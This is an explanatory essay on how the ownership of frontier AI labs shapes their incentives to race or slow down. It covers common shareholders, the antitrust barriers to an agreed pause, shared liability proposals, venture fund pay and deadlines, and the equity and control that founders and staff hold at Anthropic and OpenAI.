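None of this research tested founder-controlled AI labs, and each channel of influence it describes is weak for a fund that owns 1 to 2% of one. Voting is the simplest of these channels. About 57% of Anthropic's stock is Class A. A fund with 1.5% of the company, all in Class A, has about 2.6% of the Class A votes and 1.3% of the general vote, of which the founders hold 61%. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the directors, so the same fund has no say in who they are. Shareholders rarely vote on operating decisions, and are unlikely to vote on a release date.

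Voting on executive pay gives the fund little additional leverage. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 1.8% of the company, and a vote against a bonus plan would not change the incentive that stake gives them. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's recapitalisation, so his reasons for moving fast probably have little to do with a share-based pay plan.

A board seat would give a fund real influence, but a fund that owns 1 to 2% of a lab is unlikely to get one, and could not hold one at each rival lab without legal risk. American antitrust rules generally bar a person or organisation from serving on the boards of competing companies, according to Garfinkle (2026), *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz because two of its partners sit on the boards of Databricks and Fivetran,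 which compete in data software.

The rule has not stopped competitors from sharing directors. A 2025 study in the Columbia Law Review, co-written by Mark Lemley of Stanford, searched records of more than 75,000 companies. It found 1,777 cases in which one person sat on the boards of two direct competitors, and 4,632 in which two employees of the same investment firm each sat on one of the two boards. Lemley says that shared directors do not want either company to hurt the other, and may encourage the two to merge. Sequoia had partners on the boards of both DoorDash and Instacart when DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for $17 billion.

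The remaining possibility is inattention, where a common owner may not complain when one of its companies loses ground to another. This could help a chief executive who wanted to slow down, and Amodei and Altman both said in September 2026 that they did. But inattentive investors remove only the pressure they were applying themselves. Founders, customers and competitors would still push for speed, and investors with stakes of 1 to 2% could not have dismissed the chief executive for going slowly anyway.

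Private labs also need new money from investors, who can put pressure on a lab by withholding it. Research on listed companies rarely covers this kind of pressure. In February 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise $100 billion. An investor who withheld $200 million would have reduced that by 0.2%, and other investors were eager to take its place. Many funds would have to refuse together to have any leverage.

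Gerardi and colleagues think common ownership is more likely to matter among venture-backed companies, where investors usually have more control and own fewer kinds of business. Several studies found that companies with the same venture investor exchange information, which affects their innovation, alliances and fundraising. The investors in those studies often had large stakes and board seats, which today's shared owners of the labs lack. If the labs' investors did pass on useful knowledge, they could also speed up AI development.

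### Why shared owners might want faster AI

Companies often learn from each other's research. Suppose Lab A could spend $10 billion on a project that would earn it $8 billion, while the techniques it published would earn its rivals another $4 billion. An investor who owned only Lab A would reject the project, but one with equal stakes in all the labs would approve it. The economists Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed in 2019 that common ownership can increase research spending when such spillovers are large enough. *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, by the four economists who studied managers' pay, similarly argues that shared owners encourage innovation among companies with related technology and tend to discourage it among those whose products compete closely.

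AI labs have related technology and competing products, so theory alone can't establish whether common ownership increases or reduces innovation among them. One of the better-designed studies in the 2023 review found that common ownership led to more product development and investment in industries where knowledge spreads easily. The same reasoning applies to safety, because a testing method that one lab develops and others copy is worth more to an owner of all the labs than to an owner of one.

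Investors who own stakes in the labs' customers have another reason to want better AI. Sequoia has backed several legal AI start-ups, and such companies often build their products on the labs' models. Those start-ups benefit if the labs compete to offer stronger models at lower prices. A fund that held stakes in two labs and fifty such start-ups might prefer the labs to keep racing.

Large employers are customers too, and their shareholders may gain from automation in particular. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues reported in 2026 that common ownership steers companies towards replacing labour. When one company hires more people, it pushes up the wages that other companies in the area have to pay. An investor who owns several of those companies bears the increase at all of them, so has more to gain from technology that reduces hiring.

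To test this, they followed American companies affected by mergers between investment firms from 1990 to 2010. When a merger increased common ownership among companies hiring from the same local workforce, a company's chance of producing an automation patent in a given year rose by 3.79 percentage points from a base of 43%. Employment growth fell by about 3.8 percentage points a year. Neither effect appeared when the commonly owned companies hired in different areas, and patents unrelated to automation did not increase.

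The study uses investor mergers, a method Lewellen and Lowry criticised, but its comparison between shared and separate labour markets makes it harder to attribute the results to some general difference between the companies. The results also held when the data stopped before the 2007 crisis. The study suggests that owning a cross-section of employers can increase demand for what the labs sell. It doesn't show that investors pushed any lab to go faster, because the patents belonged to companies automating their own production, long before current AI models.

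### The law against an agreed slowdown

Shared investors who did want labs to develop AI more slowly would face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but when competitors agree to restrict output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without weighing the two. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to four versions of a pause that labs would begin when a model showed dangerous capabilities.

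| Form of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may treat it as an output restriction |
| Each lab signs with the same outside auditor and pauses when another lab's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor with objective tests would help the labs' case |
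| A law requires the pause | None |

Felstead writes about labs, but the same distinctions probably apply to shareholders. A fund can ask one lab to delay a model because the delay would protect the fund's other holdings. But if it tells the lab that a rival has promised to wait, and takes the lab's answer back to the rival, it may be helping to arrange an unlawful agreement. Gerardi and colleagues consider the threat of lawsuits a reason to doubt that common owners give such instructions, and know of no evidence that they do. Even if the federal government chose not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could.

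The safest legal route is therefore also the least effective. In Gan's three-lab model, limiting one lab lowered the risk of catastrophe only about 27% as much as applying the same limit to all three. Shared investors could more easily promote joint safety testing, which courts would probably judge by weighing its benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without agreeing to slow down.

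### Making each lab pay for its rivals' accidents

A legal rule could also expose labs to the cost of each other's accidents, even if they had no shareholders in common. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier labs would have to cover the rest, with riskier labs paying larger shares. Friedman models this on American state guaranty associations, through which insurers collectively cover a failed insurer's claims. Friedman expects labs would then monitor each other more closely, share safety techniques and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many large law firms have done.

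The Lab A example shows whose interests this would change. Speeding up adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs $8 trillion. Lab A is worth $1 trillion, its rivals are worth $4 trillion in total, and no lab can pay more than it is worth. The table gives the expected gain or loss for investors with 10% stakes.

| Investor | Only Lab A is liable | All labs are liable |
|---|---|---|
| Owns only Lab A | +$9bn | +$9bn |
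| Owns all the rivals but not Lab A | −$7bn | −$11bn |
| Owns every lab | +$2bn | −$2bn |

Under shared liability, an investor with stakes in every lab would oppose the faster release, but an investor who owns only Lab A would be no more cautious than before. Lab A already stood to lose everything it had, and the new rule only makes the other labs pay the damages Lab A can't cover. The proposal therefore depends on what those labs can do to make Lab A more cautious. They could share safety tools at little legal risk. An agreement to slow down would again raise the antitrust problem, and investors with stakes in every lab would still lack the votes to impose one.

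Shared liability could even give a lab another reason to go first. Suppose the lab has four rivals worth $1 trillion each. An $8 trillion accident would bankrupt all five labs, whoever caused it. Under ordinary liability, a lab that lets a rival release first avoids the $10 billion expected cost of an accident. Under shared liability, it faces that cost either way, so it may as well compete for the profits. The shared loss cancels out of its decision, as it does in Tan's race model.

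Friedman says the shared payments could begin at a fixed threshold instead of at bankruptcy. If Lab A had to pay only the first $200 billion, its expected cost would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, and it would have less reason to be careful. Friedman also suggests estimating each lab's riskiness partly from its computing power and AI revenue. Both measure size better than caution, so a formula that relied on them could charge a careful large lab more than a reckless small one. Giving labs credit for verified safety work would reward caution directly, but someone would have to inspect the labs closely.

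## Venture funds' payoffs, deadlines and appetite for risk

Many of the investors with stakes in rival labs are venture capital funds. The people who run these funds collect part of any profit but bear very little of any loss. Their pay can therefore encourage gambles that leave the fund's own investors worse off, even before counting the harm to the rest of the economy.

### How a venture fund works

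A venture fund is usually a partnership. Its limited partners, mostly pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions, supply nearly all the money. Its general partners, or managers, choose the start-ups, negotiate terms and sometimes sit on boards. The first venture partnership, formed in 1958, was modeled on oil-exploration partnerships, which usually lasted ten years (Barrot, *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, 2014). Nearly all venture funds still last about ten years. That gives managers time to build up companies that nobody would buy today, and gives the limited partners a date by which they should have their money back.

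Managers earn a yearly fee, typically 2% of the money investors have committed, and a share of the profits, typically 20%, known as carried interest. Huether, Robinson and colleagues (2017) give the standard ranges as 2 to 2.5% and 20 to 25%. On a $1 billion fund, a 2% fee adds up to $200 million over ten years whether or not the fund makes money, though many funds charge less in later years.

A few investments produce most of a venture fund's profit. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites data from a large investor in venture funds showing that about 6% of investments generated about 60% of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times its cost, and in the very best funds about 70 times. The very best funds also had more losing investments than other funds. Managers tolerate failure because one success can outweigh many losses. If a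 fund splits its money equally among 20 start-ups, it triples its money even if 19 become worthless, provided the other returns 60 times its cost. Managers also cannot avoid the failures by choosing more carefully, if *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) is right that nobody can know a start-up's chances until someone has invested.

Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors tend to push founders to take more risk, whereas scholars used to describe them as monitors who keep founders from taking too much. A fund can spread its risk over 20 companies while a founder cannot, so the fund wants each company to take bigger gambles than the founder would choose. In their account, fund managers win founders over by letting them sell some shares early and keep their jobs in bad times, and by softening the consequences for them if the company fails.

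### A gamble that pays the managers and costs their investors

Suppose a fund's only investment is $1 billion in a lab. If the lab proceeds cautiously, the stake will certainly be worth $2 billion. If it moves fast, the stake has a 30% chance of being worth $6 billion and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. The fund's managers receive 20% of any profit.

| | Cautious path | Fast path succeeds (30%) | Fast path fails (70%) | Fast path on average |
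|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $2.0bn | $6.0bn | 0 | $1.8bn |
| Managers' profit share | $0.2bn | $1.0bn | 0 | $0.3bn |
| Outside investors' profit | $0.8bn | $4.0bn | −$1.0bn | $0.5bn |

The fast path is worth $200 million less on average, but the managers expect to earn $100 million more from it, while outside investors expect to earn $300 million less. Managers share in profits but not losses, so their payoff is convex. It rises with success but stops falling once the investment's value drops to the $1 billion the fund paid. The managers would choose the fast path if its chance of success were above 20%, while their investors would need more than 36%.

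Managers usually put in some of their own money, but rarely enough to change this. If they had put in 1% of the $1 billion, the fast path would reduce the expected profit on their $10 million by about $3 million.

The fund's other investments matter more. Many funds calculate the managers' share from the combined profit on all their investments, so a loss on the lab can cancel profits made elsewhere. The next table shows the same choice with the results of the other investments included.

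| Result on the fund's other investments | Managers' share, cautious path | Managers' expected share, fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $1bn | 0 | $0.24bn |
| No profit or loss | $0.20bn | $0.30bn |
| Profit of $1bn | $0.40bn | $0.36bn |
| Profit of $2bn | $0.60bn | $0.56bn |

Once the other investments have earned more than about $0.7 billion, the managers prefer caution too. Managers of a losing fund have the strongest reason to gamble, since the cautious path would earn them nothing. Real funds show some of this pattern. The published version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* reports that managers choose less innovative companies after performing well early on, which Barrot attributes to their option-like pay. Barrot also cites a study of buyout funds, which purchase whole companies. It found that younger funds made riskier purchases late in life, especially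 if they had done badly earlier.

The lab's own success also makes managers more careful. If the fast path still triples the cautious value with probability 30%, managers prefer caution once the cautious value exceeds seven times what the fund paid. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, Asianet Newsable gathered press reports of what its backers had invested and what their stakes were worth. Menlo Ventures had turned about $1 billion into $14 billion, and Spark Capital had turned $777 million into $7 billion. If managers received 20% of the profit on each stake separately, those at both firms would reject the gamble. Iconiq's managers would accept it, because the firm had invested $6 billion and held $17 billion, less than three times its cost. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks each invested $2 billion only in May 2026, so they have had less time to build up a profit they could lose. These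 are reported sums and the firms' pay terms may differ, but the figures suggest that a lab's latest investors have more to gain from a gamble than its early backers.

The example also makes risk look worse for outside investors than it has often been. Broughman and Wansley cite research in which the 25% of funds with the most company-specific risk earned 2.55% more per quarter than standard models predict, while the 25% with the least earned 1.6% less. A pension fund might therefore be glad that its managers take risks. The case against the fast path then has to rest on its effects on people outside the fund.

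### Damage beyond the stake

If the fast path's chance of success rises to 40%, its average value becomes $2.4 billion, and managers and outside investors both prefer it. But failure might also injure other people. If the fund's proportionate share of that damage is $3 billion, its share of the expected damage is $1.8 billion, while the fast path's expected gain over the cautious one is $0.4 billion. If shareholders had to pay for the damage, the fund would choose caution.

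Limited liability caps each shareholder's loss at the value of its shares. In the example, failure has already made the stake worthless, so a further $3 billion of harm costs the fund nothing. Changing the managers' pay would not help, since the outside investors benefit from the same protection.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists this among several reasons why AI developers may take too little care, along with competition for market share and overconfident founders. The paper's author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in its proposal that labs should have to carry insurance, but the reasoning about liability applies regardless. The fund managers' share of profits can explain why a venture fund would be keener on risk than a sovereign wealth fund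 with the same stake, but limited liability cannot, because it protects every shareholder.

### Whether reputation holds managers back

Managers hope to raise another fund, usually before the current one ends, and investors may refuse to give more money to a manager whose risky bet failed. Suppose that losing the whole lab stake would cost the managers $150 million in future income. Failure has a 70% probability in the original example, so the expected cost is $105 million, slightly more than the $100 million that the fast path added to their profit share.

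That is a realistic size for the effect. Chung, Sensoy and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows* that performance affects managers' income through later fundraising about as much as through their current profit share. The effect was weaker for venture funds than for buyout funds, and weaker for managers who had already raised several funds, because investors had less to learn about them.

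But managers also need good performance to raise future funds, and in venture capital that comes from rare successes. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025), venture investors often care less about losses on individual companies than about missing a huge winner. If a successful gamble on the lab would let the managers raise a much larger fund, repeat dealing would increase their appetite for risk. Sequoia backed FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that took billions from its customers, without taking a board seat, and apologised to its investors in 2022. Four years later, Sequoia was able to invest a reported $3 billion in Anthropic.

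Venture firms also want a good reputation among founders, who can choose their investors. Founders Fund has a policy of never replacing founders, and Andreessen Horowitz has made protecting founder chief executives central to its strategy. Broughman and Wansley argue that such reputations win firms better deals but weaken their oversight. If a firm became known for forcing founders to delay products, the next promising lab might choose another investor.

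The prospect of future deals probably restrains fund managers from cheating their investors or betraying founders, since both groups can refuse to work with them again. Strangers injured by an AI accident have no business to withhold, so their injuries affect a manager's reputation only if investors or founders care about them.

### What the ten-year deadline rewards

A fund that triples its money in three years earns 44% a year, but one that takes ten years earns less than 12%. Managers therefore prefer early sales even when the deadline is distant. Paul Gompers found in 1996 that young venture firms took companies public earlier than older firms did, to build a record before raising their next fund.

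Barrot tested the deadline's effect on 3,435 funds that invested between 1980 and 2010. Older funds chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older, and had raised half a financing round more, than those chosen by funds in their first three years. Corporate venture funds and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their profits and don't have to close by a set date, showed no such shift. This makes it more likely that the deadline, rather than something else about ageing funds, caused the shift. The shift was also stronger among experienced firms, which often run several funds at once and can give long projects to their youngest funds.

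These results cover which companies funds chose, not how funds treated the companies they already owned. They suggest that a deadline encourages safer, more mature investments, whereas the profit share encourages the opposite in a struggling fund. Pressure to mature could lead a lab to release products, sign up customers and prepare to go public, while long research projects with no early revenue, possibly including slow safety research, would suffer. But a fund about to sell its shares has a strong reason to avoid an accident or scandal before the sale.

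Anthropic's early history fits venture funds' preference for quick revenue. Venture firms at first dismissed it as a science project, and more than 20 turned it down, according to one of its investors cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Its first money came instead from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Spark led a funding round in 2023.

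Anthropic then listed about three and a half years after Spark's first investment, long before an ordinary fund from that time would have had to close. Funds can also sell private shares to other investors before a listing. The ten-year limit is therefore unlikely to have forced any decision at the lab, although a wider shortage of cash may have made investors eager for the listing. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) reports that the median fund started in the past decade had paid out less than its investors had put in. Many of those funds are still young, so they will not necessarily lose money. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the American venture capital association, estimates that listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could together be worth nearly $2.5 trillion, more than all of this century's earlier listings combined.

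### Liquidation preferences and funds with one company

Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which often carry a liquidation preference. If the company is sold, holders of these shares can take back what they paid before the founders and staff receive anything. Suppose the fund paid $1 billion for 10% of the lab, the fast path failed, and the lab could still be sold for $1 billion. The fund would receive $100 million with ordinary shares, but the full $1 billion with a liquidation preference if no other investor had the same right.

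With ordinary shares, the fast path is worth $1.87 billion to the fund on average, less than the cautious path's $2 billion. With the preference, the fast path is worth $2.5 billion, so the fund does better by choosing it. The founders would receive nothing from a $1 billion sale, so they have little reason to accept such an offer if any chance of a larger success remains. Broughman and Wansley argue that funds use preferences partly to make founders' shares behave like options in this way. A preference is useless, though, if the lab ends up worth nothing. It also normally ends when a company lists, because preferred shares then convert into common shares. Preferences could therefore influence a lab's investors only while it is private.

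In venture capital, a special purpose vehicle is a fund set up to buy shares in one company. As the labs' financing rounds outgrew ordinary venture funds, Menlo created one in 2024 to pool money from many small investors into a single $750 million holding in Anthropic. Thrive Capital did something similar for OpenAI.

These vehicles lack the protection that other investments gave in the second table. A vehicle that holds only one company has no other profits that a failure could cancel, so managers who take a share of its profits face the original choice between $0.2 billion and $0.3 billion. They may become cautious once the lab's value has risen far enough, as Anthropic's has for its 2024 investors. One manager also controls any votes that come with the shares the vehicle holds. Menlo controls the entity that holds the $750 million investment, so the people who supplied the money do not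 deal with Anthropic as shareholders.

### How much of the labs' money comes from venture funds

GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026) counts OpenAI's $122 billion round and Anthropic's rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion as venture investments. But Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia together committed about 90% of the OpenAI money, so conventional venture funds could have supplied at most about a tenth of it.

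Anthropic relied more on investment firms, but many of these differ from the ten-year partnership. Coatue, Altimeter and Dragoneer are crossover investors, which buy both private and listed shares and so have less need to sell when a company goes public. When a sovereign fund such as Singapore's GIC buys shares directly, it has no outside manager taking 20% of the profit and no date by which it must close. It still has limited liability and wants its investment to grow, but the worked example describes its incentives poorly because the fund would lose as much on a fall as it would gain on an equal rise.

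Venture managers also have little power to force a lab to move fast. Among American start-ups, venture investors controlled 37.3% of boards after the first major funding round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017. Spark is a partial exception, because one of its investors, Yasmin Razavi, joined Anthropic's board after the 2023 round. Her seat gives the firm information and a voice, but its reported $7 billion stake is only about 0.5% of the company, and the trust and the founders still control the board.

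Venture funds can have more influence over which labs exist than over what an established lab does. A young company that promises rapid growth may find funding while a slower one closes, without any investor casting a vote. PitchBook and NVCA report that AI accounted for 82.7% of American venture investment by value in the third quarter of 2026. That spending is not evidence that investors prefer careless labs, and Anthropic attracted its investors while presenting itself as a company that puts safety first.

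### Why pension money brings so little influence

Pension funds and endowments supply much of venture capital, and their other holdings would suffer from an economy-wide AI accident. Suppose a pension fund with $200 billion in assets supplied 5% of the venture fund in the example, and that the fast path has the 40% chance of success at which outside investors prefer it. The pension fund's expected profit from the lab would rise by $10 million. If the fast path also added a 1% chance of permanently destroying 3% of the pension fund's other assets, the pension fund would lose an expected $60 million elsewhere, so it should want the lab to be cautious. The venture managers, whose profit share depends only on their own fund, would expect to gain $200 million from the fast path.

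The partnership gives the pension fund few ways to act on that interest. The pension fund commits its money before the managers have chosen most of the companies, and it normally cannot withdraw the money for ten years. The managers vote the partnership's shares. The law has traditionally protected limited partners from the partnership's debts only if they stay out of running it, which discourages them from giving instructions about a particular company.

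Most pension funds would not want venture managers to avoid risk in general. Venture capital is a small part of their assets, and the failure of one start-up hardly affects them, so Broughman and Wansley count this diversification as a reason for pension funds to accept bold strategies. They would need a manager who takes risks that stay inside the start-up and avoids risks that could spread to the whole economy, but managers usually get the same share of profits from either kind.

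A pension fund could ask for such a commitment before investing in a firm's next fund, while it can still refuse. But the best-known venture firms have many willing investors, and a pension fund that makes difficult demands may lose its place. PitchBook and NVCA report that in 2026 most new capital commitments went to large, established managers, while smaller firms struggled to raise money. The managers most likely to own part of a lab are therefore among those that depend least on any single pension fund's money.

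Influence also shrinks at each step. If a pension fund supplies 5% of the money in a venture fund that owns 1% of a lab, the pension fund's look-through stake in the lab is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. Even if the venture fund's manager agreed to act for all its investors, it could cast only the votes attached to the 1% stake.

When a company goes public, venture funds often give the shares to their outside investors instead of selling them. Pension funds could then receive Anthropic's Class A shares and vote them directly. But many will probably sell them the same day, because they invest in venture funds to get cash back and already own listed shares through other funds.

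## Founders and employees with most of their wealth in one lab

Founders and long-serving employees have much of their wealth in one lab, and the lab depends on their votes, their work or both. A pension fund that owns part of the lab, by contrast, has almost no influence over it and can easily survive its failure. Having so much to lose could make founders and employees afraid to take risks with the lab, but the hope of an enormous payoff, especially from stock options, could also make them eager to take those risks.

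### When concentrated wealth makes people cautious

Most people value an extra dollar less the richer they are. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Suppose a founder's shares will be worth $10 billion if the lab is careful. If it rushes, they will be worth either $25 billion or nothing. Someone who valued every dollar equally would rush if the chance of the $25 billion outcome was above 40%. A founder with logarithmic utility needs a higher chance, and how much higher depends on what they own outside the lab.

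| Founder's wealth outside the lab | Chance of success needed to rush |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 88% |
| $280 million | 80% |
| $20 billion | 50% |

Stock options can reverse the result. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the shares will be worth only that price when the lab is careful, the option holder gains nothing from care and will find rushing attractive however unlikely it is to succeed. But once the shares are worth many times the fixed price, the holder has almost as much to lose as a shareholder.

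Some people at Anthropic hold mostly options and others mostly shares. Financial Express reports that options make up about 98% of the 9.5 million shares attributed to its finance chief, Krishna Rao, who joined in April 2024. Options are about 1% of the founders' holdings. Anthropic's valuation has risen at least 17-fold since March 2025, so any options from Rao's first months there now behave much like shares. The incentive to gamble is therefore strongest for recent hires whose options have not yet gained much value.

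Studies of ordinary companies have found less risk-taking under undiversified owners and more when executives receive larger option grants. Mara Faccio, Maria-Teresa Marchica and Roberto Mura (2011) reconstructed the portfolios of large shareholders in European companies and found that companies made less risky investments when the controlling shareholder was undiversified. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend (2017) studied American executives whose option grants changed in size because of schedules set years earlier. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by roughly 3 to 4%, largely because the company borrowed more.

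Todd Gormley, David Matsa and Todd Milbourn (2013) studied companies that faced a new risk of lawsuits after scientists linked chemicals in their workplaces to cancer. Managers whose pay gave them less reason to take risks were more likely to cut debt and research and to build up cash. These steps protected the company's finances, but not necessarily its workers. Chris Armstrong and Rahul Vashishtha (2012) found that stock options led chief executives to take more market-wide risk, but not more company-specific risk. Executives can offset market-wide risk in their own investments, whereas diversified investors can't get rid of it.

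The research therefore suggests that a founder with a large block of shares and little other wealth will be careful with the company, while someone with new options or plenty of money elsewhere will take more risks. Neither prediction covers harm to outsiders. In Gan's race model, a losing lab ends up worth a quarter as much as the winner, so even a cautious founder may see a faster release as the safer choice.

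### What founders and staff have sold and pledged

Private companies let staff sell shares through tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy them at a set price. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists three tender offers at OpenAI since late 2024. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one that Anthropic planned in 2025.

| Offer | Company valuation | Amount | Limit per person |
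|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $157bn | $1.5bn | $10m |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5bn | Several hundred million dollars | 20% of holdings, up to $2m |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500bn | $6.6bn | $30m |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852bn | About $7bn | Not reported |

More than 600 current and former employees sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, for an average of about $11 million each (Mint, *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, a limit OpenAI had tripled because investors wanted more shares (The Decoder, *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*). Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put combined staff sales at OpenAI and Anthropic at $14 billion by June 2026, before OpenAI's August purchase.

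These share sales have mixed effects on restraint. An employee with $30 million in the bank can afford to resign over safety, but also has less to lose financially if the lab takes a gamble that fails. Before a sale, staff have a reason to avoid anything that might lower the price or scare off buyers, such as a scandal or a long pause in development.

Leaders have sold a much smaller share of their holdings. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion, or 3.5% of the company at its March valuation. Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, about 1.4% of their holding. At the $1.1 trillion valuation based on existing shares, each received roughly $280 million (the figure in the first table) and kept nearly $20 billion in Anthropic stock.

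The founders also have reasons to keep their shares. The Straits Times reports that a founder who sells too many can lose their place in Founder LLC, the company that casts the founders' controlling vote. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) says that founders cannot sell more until after first-quarter results, while some employees could sell some of their shares on the first day of trading.

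The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, worth about $110 billion at the same valuation. The pledge weakens the idea that they are racing to get rich, but it could make them more willing to gamble. An extra billion dollars may change little in a founder's life, but it could still buy a lot of vaccines. A founder who valued every charitable dollar equally would be back at the 40% threshold.

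Founders and employees can sometimes keep their influence over a lab after giving shares away. Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts, Financial Express reports. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI blogger thezvi, employees' special votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that reading is right, the trust can check the founders only when employees do not side with them.

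### Why OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. At the time, OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff equity at a valuation of more than $80 billion, about three times its value early that year. The sale would have fallen through if the company had collapsed.

Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and staff who held valuable equity. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a broader explanation in a 2024 podcast interview. She said staff had been led to believe that either Altman would return immediately or the company would be destroyed. Some stood to make a lot of money from the sale, while others loved their team or cared about their work. She also said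 people were afraid to oppose Altman.

The board had given staff little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter and said he regretted his part. If OpenAI already required staff to wait two years before selling equity, as it did in 2025, many signers had joined too recently to sell any, although their equity could still lose its value.

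Money was therefore a strong reason for some employees to sign, but it can't explain all 700 signatures. Nobody has published evidence on whether employees with more equity to sell were more likely to sign. Microsoft's promise to match the staff's pay made their threat to leave more believable, though it was unclear what would have happened to the equity they already held.

The crisis is also weak evidence of whether employees wanted to race. They were opposing an abrupt dismissal that threatened the company, and the directors had not asked them to support a slower timetable. Staff who cared strongly about safety could have signed for the same reasons as everyone else.

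An employee who dissents alone has far less power than 700 acting together. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former staff who refused to promise not to criticise the company. Such a threat is more effective against employees who have more of their wealth in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

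### The case for leaving founders in control

People who control a company but own little of it lose little money by refusing to release a dangerous product. If such a product would add $40 billion to Anthropic's value, refusing to release it would cost the founders, who hold about 12.6% of the company, about $5 billion, or only $1 billion after the 80% pledge. No shareholder vote could force them to release it. A trust with no stake would lose nothing by refusing. If thousands of dispersed shareholders controlled the company instead, they would gain from the higher share price and could replace a board that refused.

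The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani offer a more general defence in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that entrepreneurs want control so they can follow a strategy they sincerely believe will earn unusually high returns, even if outsiders cannot see why. Henry Ford, for example, clashed with his early backers, who wanted cars to sell before he was satisfied with the design. The power to remove an entrepreneur protects investors from one who is wrong or dishonest, but they may use it to end a good plan too soon. Goshen and Hamdani think the parties should be free to settle this trade-off by contract.

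Goshen and Hamdani's theory fits founders who think careful AI will win more customers in the end. It does not fully cover a lab that turns down profit for the public's sake, because they assume the founder's vision is meant to enrich all shareholders. Anthropic, by contrast, warns investors that its decisions may conflict even with their long-term financial interests, and NDTV Profit reports that the company may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its mission.

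In its prospectus, Anthropic gives examples of work it has held back. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and decided not to build image and video generators so that it could spend the computing power on research and safety. The Mythos decision is better evidence for the theory because Anthropic already had the product and considered it dangerous, whereas a company short of computing power might skip image and video generators for purely commercial reasons.

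According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic also makes the broader claim that reducing AI's risks requires control and capital in fewer hands. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* notes that Anthropic warns in the same prospectus that AI could concentrate power and wealth in harmful ways. These claims are compatible only if the few people in charge are the right ones and remain so.

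### What lasting control can cost

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel challenge that assumption in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder who is the best person to lead a company when it lists may not be 20 years later, when the technology has changed or the founder has aged. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the losses from their mistakes. But they have little reason to give up control, since they would lose its private benefits and get only a fraction of any gain in the company's value.

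The founders bear only a fraction of what Anthropic loses through restraint, and the same is true of what it loses through bad decisions. If they valued a decision at $1 billion for reasons of their own, such as prestige, they would come out ahead even if it cost Anthropic nearly $8 billion, or nearly $40 billion after the pledge. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

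Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that founder control should expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend it. Some evidence supports a time limit. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies that give founders extra votes start out with higher valuations than similar companies, but lose that advantage roughly six to nine years after listing. Anthropic's founder share has no time limit. The Legal 500 reports that the first draft of the prospectus did not include the share and left control with the trust.

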